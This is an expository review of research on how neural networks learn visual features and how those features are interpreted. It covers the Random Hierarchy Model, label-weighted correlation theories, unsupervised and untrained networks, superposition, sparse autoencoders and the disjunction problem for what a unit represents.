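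Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, looked for a relation that they could derive instead of guess. When training with weight decay has converged, the pull of the weight decay on each weight must exactly balance the push from the errors. Writing λ for the strength of the weight decay, hᵢ for the input to a layer on the i-th training example, and gᵢ for the rates at which the loss changes with the responses of the layer's filters, the balance is

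W = −(1/nλ) Σ gᵢ hᵢᵀ

Multiplying both sides of the equation for W by Wᵀ gives their formula for the filter covariance. The equation for W resembles the result for the first step, because each filter is still a weighted sum of the inputs to its layer at the end of training. However, the weight of an input is now the amount by which the loss would fall if the filter responded to it a little more strongly.

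In fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the final weights better than the ansatz did, though it matched the weights poorly for most of training. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explained why the ansatz usually works. For a broad family of kernel machines, the two formulas differ only in how they measure the similarity of two training examples, and the two measures tend to agree. They can disagree, as in a constructed task where the correct output was 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and all but about one in 100,000 examples had x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = 0. On those examples the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so the ansatz predicts large weights on those two inputs. But the trained network had its large weights on x₃ and x₄, which it needed for the rare examples. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the ansatz scored below 0.07 and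 the new formula scored 0.994.

### Features with interchangeable versions

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied what depth is good for, using artificial data whose structure they knew completely. In their Random Hierarchy Model, a class generates a few high-level features, as "car" might generate wheels and windows. Each feature generates a group of s features at the next level down, and so on for L levels. At every step there are m interchangeable versions to choose from, called synonyms, much as a wheel can have spokes or a hubcap. The researchers draw the lists of synonyms at random when they set up a task and then keep them fixed, and no group of lower-level features can stand for two different things. The network receives only the bottom level and the class label.

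Suppose there are two classes and three levels, and each class or feature above the bottom level can be expanded into any of three pairs of features at the level below. Each input then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 bottom-level features. Generating an input takes one choice of pair for the class, two for the features in that pair, and four for the features below them. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among three options, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 inputs per class and 4,374 altogether.

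Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on growing numbers of examples, and counted a task as learned when the error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. Networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels needed about

P = n_c × mᴸ

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. In the small case this gives 2 × 3³ = 54. The law is asymptotic: its derivation assumes that m is large, and three is not, so the figure of 54 illustrates the formula and doesn't predict what a network would need. The contrast becomes clearer as levels are added.

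| Levels | Features per input | Possible inputs | n_c × mᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 54 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,374 | 54 |
| 4 | 16 | about 29 million | 162 |
| 5 | 32 | about 1.2 quadrillion | 486 |

One task used to train networks had eight classes, eight versions and three levels. It has 16.8 million possible inputs, and the law gives 4,096 as the number of training examples needed.

Two-layer networks did not gain this advantage. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. Deep networks did not gain it either when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in the "lazy regime", where the weights move so little that the features barely change and the network learns only how to combine them. This was true even when the layers exactly matched the levels of the hierarchy. For this kind of task, a network needs both depth and features that change during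 training.

### Why so few examples are enough

A deep network can solve such a task by learning which groups of bottom-level features are synonyms. If it responds the same way to all three versions of a wheel, it has in effect replaced each version with the same symbol, and the problem left for the next layer is of the same kind but has one fewer level.

Class labels make it possible to find synonyms, which are pairs of bottom-level features that stand for the same thing, by counting how often each pair occurs with each class. Suppose pairs A and B both stand for a wheel, and 60% of the inputs with A in a certain position are cars. Which version of the wheel appears doesn't depend on the class, so 60% of the inputs with B in that position are also cars. A pair that stands for something else will usually have a different percentage.

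Gradient descent does this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the first training step of a small network that receives one group of features. A unit's response to the group μ changes in proportion to

Σ a(α) × [N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c]

where the sum runs over the classes α, N(μ, α) is the number of training examples of class α that contain μ, N(μ) is the number that contain μ in any class, and a(α) is the weight that connects the unit to the score for α. The bracket is the difference between how often the group occurs with a class and how often it would do so if it had no connection with any class. This is the label-weighted sum again, for several classes instead of two. Given enough examples, synonyms have equal counts, so the unit comes to respond to them equally.

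The number of examples needed depends on the size of the differences between groups that are not synonyms. With more versions and levels, more routes lead from a class to a given group, so the differences average out more. If v is the number of different features at each level, the relative size of the differences is about √(mv/mᴸ). The relative error in counts from P examples is about √(n_c mv/P). The two are equal when P = n_c mᴸ, which is the number of examples that the deep networks needed.

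Cagnetta and colleagues tested this explanation by exchanging synonyms in the input and measuring how much the activations inside the network changed. The activations changed a lot when the network had seen too few examples, and almost not at all once it had seen about n_c mᴸ. They also built a version of the task in which every group occurred equally often with every class, at every level. This kept the hierarchy but removed the correlation between any single part of the input and the label. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. This is strong evidence that the correlations, and not the hierarchy alone, make the features learnable.

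The original argument for the law combined experiments with approximations. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from about mᴸ examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. Their network is easier to analyse than a normal one because its filters line up with the groups in the data and each layer trains separately, from the bottom up, to predict the class directly from the first group at its level. The proof also assumes that groups with different meanings differ enough in how often they occur with each class. It doesn't show that shallow networks must fail. The evidence for that is still experiments and informal arguments.

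The proof also shows that each layer learns to turn a group of features into a list of probabilities, one per class, that an input containing the group belongs to that class. The network can't recover the hidden symbol "wheel", because nothing in the data names it, but the list serves as a substitute because synonyms share it.

A network can learn from correlations among the parts of an input as well as from their correlations with class labels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which generate data and need no labels, learn the rules of the same hierarchy from about mᴸ⁺¹ examples. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) reports that a predictive model trained without backpropagation needed about mᴸ examples.

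### From artificial data to photographs

The values of m and L aren't known for real photographs. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels (L) and between 5 and 15 versions of each feature (m), and estimated that a network would need between 1,000 and 30,000 training examples. Modern networks need a number in that range, but this is only weak support for the formula because the range is wide and the inputs are guesses.

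Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, offer a theory that they could apply directly to photographs. It starts from a weakness of the label-weighted sum. Suppose the images of one class contain two kinds of blurred edge in equal numbers. One fades evenly from left to right, with rows (1, ½, 0), and the other is its mirror image, with rows (0, ½, 1). The images of the other class are uniform. Subtracting the average brightness of each patch and doubling the result gives rows of (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) in the first class and (0, 0, 0) in the second. The label-weighted sum is therefore zero, so the first step would leave the filter at zero even though the edges identify the class perfectly.

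Products of pixels do not cancel in this way. In both kinds of edge, the first pixel times the third is −1. Dandi and colleagues therefore use a label-weighted sum of products,

C = (1/n) Σ y z zᵀ

where z is the patch, or in deeper layers the corresponding set of activations from the layer below. For the two edges, the leading eigenvector of C is a multiple of (−1, 0, 1), the edge filter once more. In general, the leading eigenvectors are the directions whose squared response differs most between the classes. The procedure keeps a number of these directions, passes them through random weights and an activation function, and repeats the calculation on the result to obtain the next layer. Dandi and colleagues derived it as an approximation to the early phase of gradient descent, for networks that start with very small weights in every layer and still smaller ones in the later layers.

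They applied it to CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into animals and vehicles. They computed the features from averages over labelled images, without backpropagation. The strongest first-layer direction responded to colour, and the next ones to local contrast and edges. In deeper layers, a feature that began as a general edge or contrast detector responded only to more specific patterns.

The theory also predicts when each feature should appear. A direction becomes learnable once the sample is large enough for the direction's correlation with the label to exceed random fluctuations. Dandi and colleagues tested this in a fully connected network by estimating each direction from increasingly large samples and comparing these estimates with one from 60,000 images. For each direction, the agreement rose sharply near the predicted sample size. This is the same threshold as in the Random Hierarchy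 Model, but here it was tested on photographs and without any assumption about versions and levels.

This account also competes with the gradient-based one. The kernel machines of Beaglehole and colleagues need a predictor that works to some extent before its gradients are informative, whereas a label-weighted average needs no predictor. For one artificial task with d input numbers, Dandi and colleagues calculate that their procedure needs on the order of d²·⁵ examples, while a fixed kernel needs d⁴. With 100 input numbers, that is about 100,000 examples versus 100 million. They argue that kernel machines that learn from gradients probably face the same obstacle as fixed kernels. This argument concerns kernel machines and doesn't contradict the correlations that Beaglehole's group measured in trained networks.

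On photographs, the procedure matched or outperformed ordinary networks when there were few images or the networks had trained only briefly. With more images and longer training, the networks did better. The procedure therefore offers a theory of how features first appear, but much of how they change later in training, when all layers change together and correct one another, remains unexplained.

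### Causes and coincidences

In all these accounts of learning from labels, a network learns a feature because its correlation with the label is strong enough to detect. The formulas contain patches, labels and errors, but no term for whether a feature belongs to the object or merely tends to appear beside it.

Suppose a network has to tell cars from boats. Wheels appear in 60% of the car photographs and none of the boat photographs, while asphalt appears in 90% of the car photographs and 5% of the boat photographs. If the two patterns are equally strong and do not overlap, the label-weighted sum gives wheels a weight proportional to 0.6 and asphalt a weight proportional to 0.85. After the first step, the filter therefore responds more strongly to asphalt than to wheels. The snow behind Molnar's wolves could become a feature in the same way.

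Later training steps can partly correct this, because they depend on the remaining errors. A car in a showroom has no asphalt under it, so its score will be too low, and the next steps will strengthen whatever else marks it as a car. But this correction requires such photographs. If every car in the training set stood on asphalt and no boat did, asphalt would never lead to a wrong answer, so no error would reduce its weight.

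The Random Hierarchy Model can't show how often this happens, because it has no backgrounds. Every feature in it helps generate the class, so a network that follows correlations can't learn an irrelevant one. But in the proof by Ren and colleagues, a layer represents a group of features only by how probable each class is when the group is present. If asphalt and wheels gave the same class probabilities, the layer would treat them as synonyms.

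A larger training set removes only some of the coincidences. If asphalt happened to appear more often in the car photographs in a sample of 50 images, the difference would probably shrink in a sample of 50,000. But if people usually photograph cars on roads, the correlation is just as strong in the larger sample and easier to detect.

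## Do the same features appear with no labels, or with no training at all?

A feature does not require labels if it also forms in a network trained without them. If it is present even in an untrained network, the architecture and random weights are enough to produce it.

### Edges from unlabelled photographs

Cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to short edges at particular positions and orientations. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that similar patterns can be learned from photographs alone. Their method, sparse coding, describes each patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns, Σ aᵢφᵢ. The patterns φᵢ are the same for all patches, while the coefficients aᵢ differ from patch to patch. Training minimises

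E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty for using many patterns at once, where λ sets its strength and σ is a scaling constant. One penalty that Olshausen and Field used is S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, a single coefficient of √2 gives a penalty of log 3, or about 1.10. Two coefficients of 1, whose squares also add up to 2, give a penalty of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Training therefore favours patterns that allow a few large coefficients to describe a patch.

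Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of scenery in the American Northwest. Most of the patterns became small, oriented edges and bars at different positions and scales. When they trained the same algorithm on artificial images made of gratings, it recovered the gratings, so the edges came from the photographs and not from the algorithm. By contrast, principal component analysis, which looks for the patterns that account for most of the variance, produced patterns from the photographs that spread across the whole patch. These looked the same when the input was random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photographs. Learning edge detectors therefore requires a suitable objective, but not labels or convolution.

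### A face unit from YouTube

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether unlabelled images could also produce a detector for something as complex as a face in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The objective again combined reconstruction error with a sparseness penalty. Each unit took input from only a small region of the layer below, as in a convolutional network, but every position had its own weights, so the network was not strictly convolutional.

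They then tested every unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one with the highest accuracy. Always answering "no face" would be right for 65% of the images, so the last column of the table gives the share of the remaining errors that a unit or filter avoids.

| Method | Accuracy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% | 0% |
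| Best unit with random weights | 67.0% | 6% |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% | 22% |
| Best of 100,000 filters copied from training images | 74.0% | 26% |
| Best unit after normal training | 81.7% | 48% |

The best unit did detect faces, but it was wrong on almost one image in five. This accuracy is slightly inflated, because Le and colleagues chose the unit and its threshold on the same images they used to score it. When they trained the network without any frames in which a standard face detector found a face, the best unit did no better than a simple filter. The training images therefore need to contain faces for a face unit to form, but they don't need to be labelled.

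Le and colleagues also trained the network further, this time with labels. It then classified 15.8% of images correctly among ImageNet's 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. But the same architecture reached 13.6% when it started from random weights, so the label-free features accounted for only about a third of the improvement.

### Learning to tell photographs apart

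A network trained to reconstruct images has to keep details that are of little use for recognising anything. Contrastive learning instead gives the network two altered copies of a photograph, such as two crops, and trains it to produce similar outputs for the copies and dissimilar outputs for different photographs. By choosing the alterations, the designers decide which differences the network should ignore, so training involves some human judgment even without labels.

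In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet's photographs with a closely related method called Barlow Twins. This method makes each output number agree between the two copies while keeping different output numbers independent of one another. They looked for units that responded more strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other things. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of these categories, and the selectivity persisted on a second set of 400 images. An AlexNet trained on class labels also developed such units.

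To find out what the units contributed to recognition, Prince and colleagues set them to zero. The network had not learned class names, so they first trained a readout on ImageNet's labels without changing the other weights. On average, the correct class was among the readout's five highest scores for 61.5% of images. Removing the face-selective units reduced this figure by 53.2 percentage points for the ten worst-affected classes, while removing the scene-selective units raised it by 2.4 points for the same classes. Prince and colleagues had chosen the ten classes using separate images, so the difference isn't due to picking the worst results. Removing random groups of the same size did not harm particular classes in this way.

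ImageNet has no class for faces, and the worst-affected classes included several dog breeds, as well as seat belts and cradles, which often appear with people. "Face" may therefore be too narrow a name for what these units detect. Also, although the training used no labels, people had collected the photographs to illustrate 1,000 classes. The YouTube frames are better evidence that features can appear without labels, although the face unit learned from them was weak.

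### What labels add

When Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to 12 self-supervised networks, trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, they found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. An AlexNet trained on scene labels had more distinct detectors than any of the 12. The task also affected which features appeared. A network that learned to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. One that learned to predict the sounds accompanying video frames had some detectors for objects and parts. Training on written captions produced many object detectors, so the supervision need not be class labels.

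The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the contrastive results. Network Dissection measures how much a unit's activation overlaps with labelled pixels, whereas Prince and colleagues compared responses to whole images. A unit can respond more to faces on average and still respond to many other things. Barlow Twins was also not among the 12 tasks. Contrastive training may produce object detectors as good as those learned from labels, but category selectivity alone can't show that it does.

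The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes work from 2023 on "Rosetta neurons", units that recur in networks with different architectures, training methods and tasks. No single set of labels can explain these units. The main thing the networks share is the visual world in their training images.

### Faces in random networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested whether any units in an untrained AlexNet respond more to faces than to other images. They showed 100 randomly initialised networks greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted every position in an activation map as a separate unit, so the fifth layer had 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units instead of 256. On average, 250 of these units in each network responded significantly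 more to faces. At their significance threshold, chance would account for about 43 at most.

The units responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, and no more to scrambled faces than to other objects, so eyes or skin texture alone did not drive them. They also responded more to faces than to other objects when the faces came from four new sets of pictures. Individual units tolerated moderate shifts of the face, but the same filter could be face-selective at one position and not at another, so the filters did not detect faces wherever they appeared.

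Baek and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate faces from other images using the units' responses. It did almost as well with 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units, but it also succeeded with units that preferred other objects. The random network preserved enough information to tell faces from other images. Because the classifier learned how to use that information from labelled examples, this is a weaker result than finding a unit that detects faces by itself.

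Later studies found less selectivity in untrained networks. In Prince and colleagues' untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of units in the first fully connected layer were selective for one of the four categories, but this selectivity disappeared on a second set of images. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) tested 35 trained networks and 20 untrained ones. To count as selective, a unit had to respond more to its preferred category than to each of the others, with a t-value above 7 in every comparison. The trained networks had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, while none of the untrained networks met the criterion across these categories. Some untrained units passed at a threshold of 3, but their preferences did not consistently carry over to new images. Baek and colleagues' new images showed only faces, while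 Dipani and Ratan Murty also used new images of bodies, scenes and objects, which may explain part of the disagreement.

A unit can pass even the strict threshold and still be a poor detector. The t-value measures how reliably two averages differ, and it grows with the number of images. Dipani and Ratan Murty used 288 pictures in most categories. With that many, if the responses to two categories follow bell curves of equal width, a t-value of 3 means the averages are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and a t-value of 7 means they are 0.58 apart. Such units would have an informedness of about 0.10 and 0.23 at the best cutoff, compared with 0.82 for AlexNet's disputed monarch butterfly unit. Selectivity in a random network therefore doesn't amount to detection, although some trained units pass the same test by a wide margin.

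Training can weaken or strengthen the preferences a network starts with. Baek and colleagues found that face selectivity fell when they trained the networks on ImageNet, which contains faces but has no class for them, and also when they used a version without recognisable faces. Selectivity rose when they added face images to the training set. Even then, the trained networks had fewer face-selective units than the untrained ones.

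### Units that seem to count

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined a report that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer of an object classifier were selective for number. The test used 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots, drawn in three styles that varied the dots' size, spacing and shape. A unit passed if its response depended significantly on the number of dots but not on the style. When Zhang and Wu gave the same architecture random weights, 12.8% of its units passed. When they increased the number of pictures for each combination of number and style from 7 to 20, the share of units that passed in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 pictures it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly.

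Zhang and Wu concluded that the original sample was too small for so many units. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because at most about 1% of units with no sensitivity to number should have passed. Most of the units that passed probably responded to size or shape as well as number. They could still pass because the test required that size and shape have no significant effect, and 336 pictures were too few to reveal one.

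In a network trained with labels for number, about 60% of the units still passed with a large sample of 100 pictures per combination. But the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when dot sizes varied by 50% more than in training, so even labelled training did not produce a general number detector.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that number-selective units in an untrained network tend to prefer the smallest or largest numbers. A unit would show the same preference if its activity merely rose or fell as more of the picture was filled. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* found that, in a network modelled on the brain, the number units present before training were not critical to the representations of number that formed during training.

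### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Researchers also compare whole layers with the brain. They often show the same images to a network and to people or monkeys, measure how much the responses differ for every pair of images, and correlate the two lists of differences. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), an untrained network matched macaque V1 better than any of the trained ones did, but not higher visual areas. Some of the trained networks had learned only 2 to 64 broad classes, including classes derived from raw pixels instead of human labels. A thesis by Farahat (2025) also reports that random convolutional networks predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex.

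It is less clear whether training makes early layers less similar to V1. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. One pass through the training data reduced the similarity to V1 by 25–90%, depending on the learning rule, while backpropagation slightly increased the similarity to an area that responds to objects. However, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that the untrained network's advantage depended on image size. It was more similar to V1 than the trained network on images 224 pixels wide, but at 32 pixels, the size used for training, both correlations were very low and the difference between them was negligible (0.046 and 0.045).

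A suitable architecture can improve a network's match to brain responses even when its weights are untrained. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner found that random convolutional networks with widened layers came close to standard pretrained models in predicting brain responses. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports random networks that surpassed pretrained classifiers, but the researchers had used brain data to search for the architectures.

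None of this requires the random filters to be edge detectors, because two systems can agree on which images are similar without sharing any detectors. Agreement with the brain also does not guarantee useful recognition. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that some untrained models already resembled the brain's responses, but all of them began with almost no resemblance to human behaviour.

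## What makes an internal state a representation of a feature?

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet, which had been trained on ImageNet's objects, to recognise scenes. One unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. Saying that the unit originally represented white dogs involves two claims. The first is that this unit, and not some other state of the network, carried the feature. The second is that the feature was white dogs and not, say, white texture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both the internal carrier and the property of the input. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the carrier, from its content, which is what it stands for.

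### Rotating the axes

At each position in an image, a layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Other directions in this space are weighted combinations of units. Earlier researchers reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them, and Zhou and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes.

Suppose a layer has only two units, one for wheels, with activation w, and one for grass, with activation g. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities, (w + g)/√2 and (g − w)/√2. A wheel alone (w = 1, g = 0) gives 0.71 and −0.71, and grass alone (w = 0, g = 1) gives 0.71 and 0.71. The first new axis responds equally to both, so neither "wheel" nor "grass" describes it. No information is lost, because subtracting the second quantity from the first and dividing by √2 gives w again.

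Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and then repeated Network Dissection. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The next layer can undo any rotation by adjusting its weights, so the rotated layer allows exactly the same classifications. To check that training also works after a rotation, they retrained the later layers of a similar network on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

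Training therefore aligns features with single units far more often than chance would. A likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own axes special. But the comparison was with random directions, which are a weak baseline because each one mixes all 256 units in the layer, with a typical weight of 1/16 for each. A carefully chosen combination of a few units could still match a concept better than any single unit does.

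Recognition doesn't depend on this alignment either. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, the network had far fewer detectors but slightly higher accuracy (50.5% instead of 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. So even if a search of single units finds no wheel detector, the network may still have one in a direction that combines several units.

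### More features than units

A space with 256 axes has at most 256 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This would explain units that respond to several unrelated things, such as those Bağcı's group described, which respond to dogs, violins and oceans.

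The simplest example has three features and two units. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

When several features are active, their directions add together. To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products, and applies the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the sum of the products is 1 for a direction with itself and −½ for a direction with either of the others.

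| Active features | Activations of the two units | Sums for the three features | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly. Two active features are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The two units can have negative activations here, as they can before their own ReLU. The second unit is positive for the second feature and negative for the third, so you couldn't tell from either unit alone that there are three features.

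The arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together. If each one appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images with any feature have more than one. If each appears in half of all images, 57% do. Larger layers can represent more features with less overlap, because two random directions in a space with 256 axes typically give a product of about 1/16 instead of ½. But these small errors add up when many features are active at once.

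The hypothesis also assumes that each feature corresponds to a single direction. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that some concepts take up several dimensions or interact with one another. An edge's orientation, for example, repeats after half a turn, so a loop describes it more naturally than a line.

### Sparse autoencoders

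If features lie in directions that don't line up with any single unit, researchers have to search for them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) writes this hypothesis as x = Σ aⱼfⱼ, where x is the list of activations, the fⱼ are the feature directions, and most of the coefficients aⱼ are zero. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding has the same form, but x is a patch of a photograph instead of a network's activations.

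A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a description. Its encoder turns x into a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), called latents. Its decoder uses them to reconstruct the activations as x̂ = W_d z + b_d, so that each latent contributes one direction, a column of W_d. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where the second term favours descriptions with few active latents. In the example with three features, an autoencoder with one latent for each direction would reconstruct any single feature exactly and any pair at half strength. Researchers then name the latents as they would name units, by looking at the images that activate them.

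Sparse autoencoders have worked on InceptionV1, a convolutional network. *Curve Detectors* described a family of units in this network, but the family had gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that fill gaps. The autoencoders also separated some units with mixed responses into clearer parts. The additional detectors are good evidence that a convolutional network can carry a feature that has no unit of its own. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the method to later layers to study how the network's parallel branches specialise.

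Most recent work concerns transformers and other newer models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to vision transformers and proposes that explanations should be testable with controlled experiments. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable latents in several kinds of model, including an image generator whose output could be steered by changing its latents. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) cautions that the images that activate a latent most strongly can mislead people about what activates it, because the cause is not always where the latent is active.

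### Do the latents match real features?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares latents with human labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The autoencoders were trained on the outputs of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. A known fault of sparse autoencoders is feature splitting, in which several latents share one concept. For example, "striped belly" might split into a latent for stripes and another for the belly region. Klotz and colleagues therefore allowed up to three latents per label. Suppose four photographs show a striped belly, one latent is active on two of them, and another is active on the other two and on one unrelated photograph. The latents have F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.57 separately and 0.89 together.

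A latent could match a label only because it responds to something that often accompanies the labelled feature, such as a typical background. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differed in one respect, for example by changing a bird's plain breast to a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. Latents that represent the changed attribute should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. Trained autoencoders did much better on this test than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. But as the set of latents in one common type of autoencoder grew to 2,048, the match with bird labels improved while the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. All the autoencoders also matched the labels much less well than simple classifiers trained on the same activations with those labels, so the autoencoders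 missed information that the activations contained.

Accurate reconstruction also does not guarantee that people can understand the latents. Chiaburu and colleagues gave a language model captions for parts of five images, along with a latent's activations on those parts, and asked it to guess what the latent detects. The language model then used this guess to predict the latent's activations on ten other images. They scored each guess by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, every autoencoder reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the activations, but average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The combination with the lowest score reconstructed 95% of the variation, and the one with the highest score 98%. Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, which leave out visual detail. Other common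 measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with one another.

For real networks, nobody has a list of the true features to check the latents against. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9%.

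They also trained autoencoders on language models while restricting some parts to random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 on a test of interpretability, where normal ones scored 0.90, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, where normal ones scored 0.72. The results show that the usual tests barely distinguish the directions found by normal autoencoders from partly random ones, and the same could be true of vision models. They don't show that the normal directions are meaningless, because one restricted version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

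Williams and colleagues question whether all the reported faults are real. Feature splitting seems to be a fault only if a network has a single correct division into features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the true one, and a network might likewise have a latent for dogs and latents for breeds, each useful for a different purpose. This is a good defence of splitting, but it doesn't apply to Korznikov's artificial data, where the true directions were known and most autoencoders missed them, or to a latent that stays on after its supposed feature has disappeared from the image.

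### A wolf unit that responds to snow

Even when we know which internal state carries a representation, it may be unclear what that state represents. Suppose a network is trained to tell wolves from huskies. Snow appears in 90 of its 100 training photographs of wolves, but in only 5 of its 100 photographs of huskies. One unit is active on exactly the 95 snowy photographs, and its activity raises the score for "wolf". For each feature the unit might represent, the table shows whether its response to four new photographs would be correct.

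| Photograph | Unit | If it stands for wolves | If it stands for snow | If it stands for white ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Active | Right | Right | Right |
| Husky in snow | Active | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Wolf on grass | Inactive | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Husky on white sand | Active | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The simplest theory is that a unit represents the feature that correlates best with its activity. Network Dissection does something similar when it names a unit after the concept that overlaps most with its activity. On the training photographs, the unit detects wolves with 95% precision and 90% recall, but it detects snow with 100% precision and recall, so by this theory it represents snow.

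However, this theory makes it hard for a unit to be wrong. Once the unit has responded to white sand, "snow or white sand" fits its activity better than "snow" does, so the response to sand counts as correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Network Dissection avoids it only because people chose the list of concepts, and "snow or white sand" is not on it. Which concept fits best also depends on the photographs. If every wolf and no husky had stood in snow, "wolf" and "snow" would have fitted equally well.

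Another theory looks at what the unit does in the network. According to Williams and colleagues, a state that contains information is a representation only if its function is to carry that information and thereby drive suitable behaviour. On this view, the face-selective units that Baek's group found in untrained networks do not represent faces, because no later part of the network had learned to use them. The wolf unit is used, but only to raise the score for "wolf" relative to "husky", and that effect fits the content "wolf" at least as well as "snow". If the network also recognised snowploughs and ski lifts, and the unit raised those scores too, "snow" would explain all its effects and "wolf" would not. The same unit with the same filter could therefore represent different things in different networks.

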